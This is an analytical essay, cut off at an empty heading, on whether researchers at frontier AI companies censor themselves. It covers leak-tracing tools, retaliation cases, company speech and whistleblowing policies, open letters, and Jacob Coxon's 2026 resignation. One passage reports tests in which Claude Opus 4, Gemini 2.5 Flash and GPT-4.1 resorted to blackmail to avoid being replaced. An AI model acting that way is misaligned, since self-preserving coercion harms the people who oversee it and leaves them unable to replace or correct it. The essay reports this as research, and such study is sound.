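A researcher who fears for her career might speak to a reporter anonymously if she believes her employer can't identify her. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a February 2026 report by The Information about a tool that could weaken that belief. When an article reveals internal matters, OpenAI's security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents, Slack messages and emails. The tool finds where the information appeared and who had access to those places. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* traces the story to a single anonymous insider, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone.

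Access records can quickly narrow a search for a leaker. Suppose an article uses facts from two documents. Forty people could open each document, but only five could open both. The security team can then start with five suspects instead of 75. All five may be innocent, because the reporter could have had two sources or one of the five could have told a friend. A cautious researcher might stay out of internal discussions of risks that she isn't working on, to avoid becoming a suspect. She would then know less about those risks. No one has reported that OpenAI's staff have stayed out of discussions for this reason.

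OpenAI has good reason to investigate leaks. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, according to the Times article in The Star. This is the kind of weakness Aschenbrenner complained about. But a leak investigation would also identify someone who had given a reporter evidence of a failed safety test, so staff would need to know what OpenAI does after identifying a leaker.

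### Proven retaliation and feared retaliation

Krupski's case is the clearest example of proven retaliation among the six. According to AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski*, he pulled a burning component out of a car at a motor show, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, thanked him and invited further comments. Krupski wrote back about missing fire extinguishers. Within weeks he found monitoring software on his work laptop. Tesla later moved him to a less visible position, disciplined him, and dismissed him in December 2021, a month after he reported concerns to two American regulators. A Norwegian court ruled in December 2024 that Tesla had retaliated unlawfully. Krupski writes on his fundraising page, *Support Truth and Justice*, that Norway's Supreme Court dismissed Tesla's appeal in March 2026.

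He received about £10,000 in total, which AIWI says fell far short of his lost earnings. So a researcher could be confident of winning in court and still expect speaking out to ruin her financially.

An American researcher would often find it harder to prove her case. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff are employed at will, which generally means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that by default no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation, though state laws and rules for particular industries may. Rejection by a different company is even harder to challenge, because the applicant may never learn the reason.

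Some evidence that employees fear retaliation comes from an open letter, A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence, which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. It asked companies to tolerate criticism and not to retaliate. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* lists seven named and six anonymous signatories. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. This is better evidence of fear than a survey answer about blacklisting, because these employees chose to hide their identities when they spoke out, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would have punished them.

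### Rivals that hire critics

Most of the signatories who gave their names have good positions. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, work at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and Kokotajlo runs another nonprofit. Neel Nanda, the only current employee who signed by name, still leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally. AIWI could not name a current employer for the other two. Some signatories took less risk than others. Ziegler had left OpenAI three years before the letter, and much of the publicity around it concerned OpenAI rather than Nanda's employer.

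Rival companies can judge the same critic differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how senior researchers who disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety left to found Anthropic, and how Jan Leike's later move there fitted a pattern among OpenAI's most safety-focused staff. An employer with that history might even count a public complaint about OpenAI's safety work in an applicant's favour. Someone who criticised Anthropic, or argued that no company should be building these models, might not find a rival as welcoming.

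Companies that badly need researchers have a reason to overlook an awkward blog post. According to Beri and Baker, Altman claimed that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Automation could weaken this protection. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. If companies need fewer researchers, they can be choosier about whom they hire, although the few they still need might become more valuable.

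Junior staff are probably more likely to be shut out than the people in these stories. Five companies can each judge a famous researcher by her papers, but may know little about a junior one beyond what her manager tells them. In the earlier example, even if each company had the same 30 per cent chance of rejecting either researcher, the chance that all five would do so would be close to 0.24 per cent for the famous one and close to 30 per cent for the junior one. The case studies can't test this well, because about 80 per cent of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample were mid-level employees or executives, and their median age was 44.

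A junior researcher may have less to lose, however. She has spent fewer years learning skills that only a frontier developer can use, and could retrain for another field more easily than a colleague of 44. That would lower *L*, the loss she faces if all five companies reject her, but being able to retrain would not help her if she wanted to stay in safety research.

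## Company rules on public statements about AI risk

A researcher who wants to warn the public while keeping her job needs to know what her company lets her say. If the rules are vague, she has to guess, and a pessimistic guess raises her perceived chance of a penalty (*p* in the decision model). Outsiders also have to guess, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published full rules on talking to reporters, posting on social media, giving talks or writing personal essays.

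### What staff may say

Google has published the most about its rules on public statements. Its code of conduct prohibits staff from revealing confidential information in outside communications, including social media posts, and from giving the impression that they speak for the company without permission. They should also check with a manager and the communications department before accepting an invitation to speak on Google's behalf. The code does not settle whether a DeepMind researcher may write in a personal capacity that Google's latest model is unsafe, if the statement reveals nothing confidential. Some staff in Britain are not allowed to do so because their contracts contain a non-disparagement clause.

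The best evidence on OpenAI's and Anthropic's social media rules comes from reporters. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes "largely freewheeling policies" that let leading researchers use X to celebrate their own work, attack rivals and comment on the AI race. She writes mainly about a small elite whom the companies badly need, some with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so a junior engineer under the same policy might expect less tolerance.

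Little is publicly known about Meta's rules for AI researchers, but the company has acted against a former employee who worked in another field. Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company. At an event in London, she stayed silent and gestured to her fellow speaker to answer whenever Facebook came up. xAI's rules are also private, and the main evidence about them is one former employee's account of a post he refused to delete.

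### Why companies restrict public statements

The most obvious reason for these rules is to protect secrets, which a speaker can give away without noticing. If a researcher mentions in a talk that her team spent three weeks testing a model twice the size of the last one, rivals learn how large the next model is and roughly when to expect it.

Companies also worry that people will mistake an employee's opinion for official policy. Gold (2026), in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told staff in a memo that they could "express their ideological beliefs in terms of who they support" but that the company would not fund political groups. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to a group supporting President Trump. Brockman and several of the company's investors had together given more than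 $100 million to another group, which opposes state regulation of AI. Many voters would probably assume that OpenAI opposed it too.

Researchers' posts can cause the same confusion. Policymakers in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies were inconsistent about regulation, and a source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. This is a fair reason to make staff label their views as their own, but a weaker reason to forbid staff from stating them, since readers who see the label know who is speaking.

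Securities law gives companies another reason to limit what staff say in public. An American company must register with the SEC before it sells shares to the public, and statements that stir up interest too early can count as unlawful offers. In 2004 Google had to add a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its listing documents. Lawyers therefore tend to tell a company's staff to say as little as possible about the company before it lists.

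Lawyers mainly worry about enthusiastic public statements, but a warning about AI can also sound like a sales pitch. Days after Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) reported that Tao Lin, who works on the company's safeguards, expected superhuman AI by the end of 2027. That forecast might frighten workers and also lead investors to expect enormous profits.

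After a company goes public, its staff may know things that could move the share price. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that, after two early chances to sell, Anthropic's employees must schedule any share sales well in advance, partly so that executives can discuss sensitive information with them more openly. If a researcher learned in such a discussion that an unreleased model had failed a safety test, the company's lawyers would want to keep her from posting it, because investors wouldn't know about it. They would have much less reason to object if she wrote that AI in general was advancing too fast.

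### Reporting a danger and arguing in public

Whistleblowing policies, which are separate from rules on public speech, are easier to find. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and in late 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to do so. Meta and Alphabet did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said another AI company, which he declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

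Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) summarises the January 2026 version of OpenAI's policy. Staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or legislators without telling the company first, and OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Disclosing confidential information without authorisation may violate the policy.

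Suppose an OpenAI researcher discovers that managers have hidden a failed safety test. Under the company's policy, she can take the evidence to a regulator but may not be allowed to post the results on X. A post saying only that OpenAI is moving too fast would reveal nothing confidential, but it also wouldn't report any specific wrongdoing, so the policy may not protect her if her manager takes offence.

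In 2025, OpenAI and xAI described their policies in response to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. OpenAI said it had confidentiality clauses that "could impact some forms of public disclosure", with exceptions for internal reports and reports to regulators. xAI said none of its agreements contained a clause that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns.

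xAI looks more permissive on that point but more restrictive in its other answers. It did not accept anonymous reports, and its investigators needed management's approval to look into any report. OpenAI accepted anonymous reports and said that its investigators could act on their own, even against senior managers. Neither company's answers show how it treats employees who publicly disagree with it without revealing secrets.

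### Three letters from staff

In the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, the signers criticized their employers, writing that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", according to The Hill. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they wanted companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline, which lets employees report dangers to the company but does not meet the signers' demand to be able to warn the public.

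In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI wrote a letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Nearly 50 OpenAI and 175 Google employees signed at first, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Clubic puts the number at nearly 1,000 by March. Signers could withhold their names, as they could with the other two letters.

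The signers accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (*Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*, The News International). Silence within a company also depends on employees not knowing where their colleagues stand. An engineer who thinks she is the only one with doubts may keep them to herself, but she would learn from a list of several hundred colleagues that others share them.

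Signing this letter took some courage, because the signers were asking their employers to reject a powerful customer's terms. But company leaders were not clearly opposed. Jeff Dean at Google had voiced support for Anthropic's position, and Altman told staff that OpenAI was seeking a contract with the same limits. In April, Google agreed to let the US military use its AI in classified work. After that, a Google employee who repeated the letter's demands was criticising a deal the company had already signed.

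"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was much larger. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A copy of the launch-day list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies, so at most 18 worked at xAI.

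By September the total had reached 1,386, according to a post by Jasmine Wang that Mowshowitz reproduces. Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers, which would put the workforce at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

On launch day, 267 signers of the pacing letter, or 24 per cent, were anonymous. In 2024, four of the five "Right to Warn" signers who still worked at one of the companies had withheld their names. Five people are too few to establish a trend, and the two letters carried different risks, so the lower share of anonymous signers on the pacing letter does not show that staff had become less afraid.

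Many of the signers' bosses supported the pacing letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did several of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to slow AI development. The signers excused their employers from acting alone, saying competition was too intense.

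An employee of Anthropic or OpenAI who signed was therefore agreeing with her company, so her signature is little evidence that she was free to disagree with it. Suppose one company punishes dissent and another tolerates it. If the chief executive signs a letter, perhaps 10 per cent of staff will sign at either company, so the number of signatures doesn't show which company tolerates dissent. But if staff write a letter demanding that the company cancel its next model, perhaps 5 per cent would sign at the tolerant company and only 0.5 per cent at the other. A result near 5 per cent would then be strong evidence that the company tolerates dissent.

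The 267 anonymous signatures are also hard to interpret. Some signers may have had a manager who disliked the letter, even if the chief executive had signed it. Others may have wanted to avoid online abuse, or worried about how the government would treat a visa application. Anonymity on this letter is weaker evidence that signers feared their employer than it was in 2024, when the signers were accusing their employers.

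### Estimates of extinction risk on camera

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, began publishing video interviews on frominside.ai with current and former staff of AI companies. One interviewee was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the 2024 letter by name. He put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

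Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the series in more detail. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company paid her.

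Nanda and Phuong discussed the end of humanity in on-camera interviews, a more visible step than adding a name to a list of 1,134. The interviews show that at least two Google DeepMind employees felt able to do this. It is not publicly known whether they had to ask permission first.

Nanda's estimate was not unusual in his field. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18 per cent. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted replied, so the true averages may differ, but a researcher who says 10 per cent is not alone. The estimate also does not disparage Google, because its truth does not depend on the company.

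Irving went further, telling Reuters that the companies exaggerated how much they needed to coordinate and that they could stop unilaterally. A current employee who said this would be telling her own employer to stop. The interviews would be better evidence that employees can speak freely if more current employees had done so.

Palisade acknowledges its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented. In the 12 interviews it had published out of 22, the only person from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who had already left. Anthropic might have discouraged its staff from taking part, but Palisade may also have known fewer people there or not yet published their interviews. A general ban at Anthropic on discussing risk seems unlikely. After Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone,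 several colleagues still there publicly endorsed his concerns, according to Curi.

Coxon wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he had heard the same people express fear. That is self-censorship if they do it to avoid embarrassing the company, but not if they think a calmer tone gives the public a more accurate picture. Coxon had just resigned in protest and may have taken the less charitable view.

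### Criticising one's own company

The risk is probably greater when an employee criticises something her own company has done. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety law that Encode had supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had intervened in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode.

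Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great, and wrote that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He argued that OpenAI must not become a power that frightens people.

Achiam's job was to think about whether OpenAI was living up to its mission, so he had more reason than most employees to comment. If even he thought the post might end his career, a junior engineer would probably have seen a greater risk. But OpenAI does not seem to have fired him over it, since he signed the pacing letter as an OpenAI employee nine months later.

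In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, who worked at xAI, posted on X his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He put Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below several OpenAI models. De Kraker said xAI told him to delete the post or be fired, because he had confirmed that Grok 3 existed. He refused and resigned, pointing out that Elon Musk, who ran xAI, had already talked about the model in public.

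Only De Kraker has given a detailed account of what happened, and a company may reasonably stop staff from predicting how an unreleased product will perform. Still, if Musk had already announced the model, its existence was no longer secret, and a colleague could easily conclude that the real offence was ranking it fourth. The case does not contradict xAI's statement that its agreements do not restrict safety disclosures, because De Kraker was not making one. But researchers who are free to disclose safety risks could still lose their jobs for giving an unflattering opinion of a chatbot.

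Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised a political group supported by Brockman, the company's president, and he later scrapped plans to give it another $25 million, according to Curi. The criticism seems to have had some effect, though Brockman may have had other reasons, and the critics may have been too valuable to punish. Even so, their criticism is better evidence of freedom to disagree than a signature on the pacing letter, because they were opposing a group that he was funding.

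Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X on 11 September 2026 that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. His colleague Mikita Balesni had written a day earlier that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

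CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI said it fired the researchers over their handling of sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers replied that board members and senior executives had known about their contacts with outside safety groups, according to Engadget. OpenAI's promise that staff may go to the authorities would not clearly cover such contacts, because a private evaluation group is not a regulator.

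If OpenAI's account is right, Korbak was correct that he could criticise the company, and he lost his job for something else. But his colleagues saw three outspoken people leave within weeks of their posts. Wang's interpretation, quoted by Engadget, was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

OpenAI could address part of this fear without discussing the three researchers. In its full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. If it also published rules on what staff may tell those assessors and who has to approve it, researchers could check them before speaking to an assessor.

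## Loyalty to the mission and to the company seen as safer

Some researchers would stay silent even if their company published clear rules and never punished a critic. Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic finds that the company rushed a test before releasing a model. She is sure nobody would fire her for writing about it. But she thinks Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and she decides not to write the article because she worries it would send customers to a company that doesn't run the test at all.

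In the decision model, this worry lowers *V*, the value she places on speaking. If she expects the article to do good worth 10 and harm worth 12, *V* is −2, and she stays silent even with no risk of a penalty and no approval process. Her restraint is therefore her own judgement rather than self-censorship. A colleague who wanted to publish the same finding, but stayed silent because she expected managers to exclude her from safety decisions, would be censoring herself. Both might say they stayed silent to protect the company's safety work.

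### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the best-known account of such choices. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave ("exit") or try to change it ("voice"). Voice can be a private complaint to a manager or a protest meant to stir up public opinion.

Hirschman thought that loyalty, in the sense of attachment to an organisation, usually "holds exit at bay and activates voice". Loyal members put off leaving and have more reason to try to fix problems by speaking up. He also thought managers listen more when they know the speaker could leave. On this view, a researcher who believes in her company's mission should complain more than a colleague who came for the salary, at least in internal meetings. She will complain in public only if she thinks publicity would help.

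Hirschman saw that loyalty could also trap people when an organisation's failures harm everyone. A customer who dislikes a toothpaste can buy another brand, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. He may stay to prevent something worse, and the worse the policy gets, the more necessary his presence seems to him. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is in a similar position, because resigning would not make her safer.

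### The argument for staying quiet

A researcher who stays quiet out of loyalty might reason from four premises:

1. My company is more careful than its rivals.
2. The world is safer if the most careful company leads.
3. Public criticism would weaken my company.
4. I can do more good from inside.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, has described parts of this reasoning. In posts quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he wrote that AI developers continue despite the risk of human extinction because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers. He said he worked at Anthropic in the hope of making extinction less likely. Marks was not arguing for silence, since he was telling the public about the risk.

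Staff at several companies may each believe that their company is the most careful, but at most one group can be right. Similar reasoning has helped to start new companies. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. In 2021, former OpenAI staff who wanted a more safety-minded company founded Anthropic. A researcher can test her belief in her own company by asking whether she would accept the same argument from someone at a rival.

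Outsiders also dispute Anthropic's claim to be different. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argued in a 2025 LessWrong post that the company was untrustworthy unless its governance changed, and accused its leaders of lobbying to weaken regulation. Staff may have better evidence than he does about how carefully Anthropic tests its models. But they usually know much less about testing at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which they would need to know to judge whether Anthropic is safer.

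Even the most careful company may not make the world safer by competing for the lead. Anthropic argued in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to them. However, building such models can also make rivals hurry. Suppose a careless company working alone would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If a careful company enters, the race makes both take more risks, and the chance of disaster becomes 8 per cent if the careful company wins and 14 per cent if the careless one does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 11 per cent. Staff at the careful company can truthfully say that the world is safer if they win than if their rival does, even though their company raised the overall risk by entering the race.

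Criticism may also improve a company rather than weaken it. OpenAI and Google both loosened their non-disparagement terms after the public learned of them, and neither change probably made the company less competitive. A researcher with a criticism should therefore ask how the company would respond. If it would repeat the rushed test properly, her article might delay the company by a few weeks and make its next model safer.

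Researchers who believe they can do more from inside an AI company have a reason to stay, but not necessarily to keep quiet. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith publicly explained his decision to work on the character of the company's AI model, Claude, while arguing that no private company should be in a position to impose the risks of AI on everyone. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who remain at AI companies to ask "how to use your leverage in staying", according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times.

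Researchers who influence a company privately can rarely prove it. Curi reports that OpenAI researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. It later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers Curi describes were also outspoken online, so any success they had would be better evidence for combining public and private pressure than for silence.

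A researcher can lose influence without noticing. Hirschman, drawing on the historian James Thomson's account of the Vietnam War, described how officials who doubted the war became the government's recognised dissenters. Their colleagues listened politely and learned to predict their objections, which made the objections easy to discount, while the dissenters felt they had done their duty. A safety researcher could guard against this by writing down in January which changes she hopes to win by December and what she will do if she wins none.

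### When the most open company gets the most blame

The argument for silence is strongest when a company has disclosed more than its rivals. Suppose two companies each find ten serious faults in their models. One publishes eight and the other publishes one. If journalists write an article about every published fault, the open company gets eight bad headlines and its rival gets one, although their models are equally faulty. The open company's managers may then decide to publish less next year. A researcher who adds a ninth criticism could help convince every company that it is better off keeping faults secret.

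In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test to avoid being replaced. The resulting headlines were about Claude. A month later, Anthropic published the results of a similar test on models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both used blackmail in 96 per cent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Readers who had seen only the first headlines could easily have concluded that the behaviour was unique to Anthropic's model.

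This is a good reason to compare companies fairly, but not to say nothing. A researcher could criticise the rushed test and point out that other companies publish no comparable results, or support a law requiring all of them to run the test and publish what they find. If staff at the most open company never criticise it, outsiders also can't tell whether it has published most of its faults or only a small share.

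### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with The Wall Street Journal, reports that he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperformed people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

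He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces posts in which Coxon also addressed the argument for staying in the race. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that no one should launch from "a private company's Slack". He was optimistic that companies could coordinate, though he thought preventing a global race might require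 a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged his former colleagues and researchers at other companies to consider calling for different conditions.

Coxon was therefore not claiming that Anthropic was as careless as its rivals. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, loyal staff may exaggerate the danger of a rival winning.

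He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. The value of the shares he gave up does not appear to be public. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held OpenAI shares, which might rise in value if Anthropic did worse, but he had attacked OpenAI in the same posts.

Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that when CNN asked for a response, the company pointed to a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger had first written that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans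 within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. In the follow-up post that Anthropic cited, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about future systems that improved themselves.

Coxon had warned about where the race was heading, but the follow-up post answered a claim he had not made. The following Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to Coxon's point in an essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei may have been planning the essay before Coxon resigned.

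Some commentators thought Coxon had revealed too little. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told Fortune (2026) that Coxon had disclosed no non-public information and that his complaint was "broad ideas-based, not specific company wrongdoing". That description is fair, so a current employee could have made most of the same argument without revealing confidential information.

The episode does not seem to have done Anthropic much commercial damage. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, yet ten weeks later Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report in The Standard. The valuation might have been higher without his posts, but staff who kept quiet for fear that one critic could cripple the company were probably wrong.

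Coxon has doubted whether he was right to leave. In November he told an audience at Stanford University that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares, he admitted he liked the money and agreed it was "blood money". A few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. By Anthropic's first day of trading, he was telling AFP that only political action could slow the companies down and that he planned to work for a nonprofit.

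### What his colleagues said

Coxon's resignation prompted colleagues to write that his views were common. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat message published by the New York Times. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that it was good that Coxon had taken "the group chat public." Six of the dozen employees the newspaper spoke to at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google said that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development.

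These messages show that at least a few people at Anthropic had voiced similar fears in private, but not how common the view was. People in a group chat about AI risk may have joined because they were worried, so "all" could mean thirty friends in a company of thousands. Employees who disagreed with Coxon also had less reason to pass their messages to a reporter. Marks wrote more broadly that many AI company staff "desperately want to slow down" and that more senior employees were generally more concerned, but he gave no numbers. The pacing letter, which hundreds of Anthropic staff had signed by then, is better evidence that concern was widespread, although its signers did not accuse Anthropic of acting irresponsibly.

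The earlier resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, was harder to interpret. He left in February 2026 and posted his farewell letter on X. He warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and said he hoped to study poetry. He also wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and within the organisation.

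Sharma did not say which decisions he meant, and his letter doesn't show why he left them out. He may have been protecting colleagues whose work he still believed in, keeping confidences, or describing an unease that had no single cause. He may also have withheld a specific criticism because he thought it would damage a company he still considered safer than its rivals, which would mean he stayed loyal to it after leaving.

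### Telling loyalty from fear

Criticism of rival companies does little to show whether a researcher is loyal to her own company or afraid of it. Curi reports that leading researchers attack rivals on X. A loyal researcher should do so freely, because she thinks the world would be safer if rivals fell behind. But a researcher who is afraid of her manager can attack rivals just as safely, and may even please the manager by doing so. Such attacks are better evidence against a fear of blacklisting, since a researcher with that fear would hesitate to offend a possible future employer.

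An observer could learn more about why researchers stay quiet by watching what happens when their beliefs change. Suppose two researchers at the same company have kept quiet about its weak safety tests, one from loyalty and the other from fear, and both become convinced that a rival is more careful. The loyal one has lost her reason for silence and will probably speak up, even though the penalties are the same as before. The frightened one will probably stay quiet until she is safe from punishment. If the company instead promised protection and both believed it, probably only the frightened one would speak up.

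Coxon's case fits the loyalty explanation fairly well. He joined Anthropic because he thought it was safer, lost faith in the race, and gave up his shares to speak out. But he resigned at the same time, so he no longer had to fear dismissal. His case would better separate loyalty from fear of dismissal if he had published the same criticism while still working there.

Hubinger spoke as a current employee, agreeing with Coxon while defending Anthropic's intentions. This is close to the loyal voice that Hirschman described. But a senior researcher whose post the company is willing to cite may have had little to fear, so a junior colleague could not safely assume the same treatment.

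An independent group could test these explanations on more people by surveying staff confidentially every year, asking which company they consider safest and whether they have withheld criticism of their own company. Suppose 60 people who had withheld criticism stop believing their company is the safest, and all still work there a year later. If 45 have since spoken up, loyalty probably explained much of their silence. If only five have, the others were probably quiet for a different reason.

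One such reason is embarrassment. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme". Within days of Coxon's resignation, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch, then at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Their contracts had not changed that week, and nothing suggests they had suddenly lost faith in their employers. But Coxon had shown them that a researcher could say such things and have respected colleagues agree in public. Some researchers may therefore have stayed silent earlier because they did not want to be the first to speak.

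## Publishing critical work outside the company

Suppose a researcher finds that her company's safety tests miss a dangerous behaviour and decides to say so publicly. She could submit a paper for company review, or she could write a blog post, work with a university colleague, take her name off the paper, talk to a reporter or resign first. Going elsewhere is self-censorship only if she would have preferred to publish through the company and feared the consequences, not if she chose a blog post just because it was faster.

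### Personal blogs and forums

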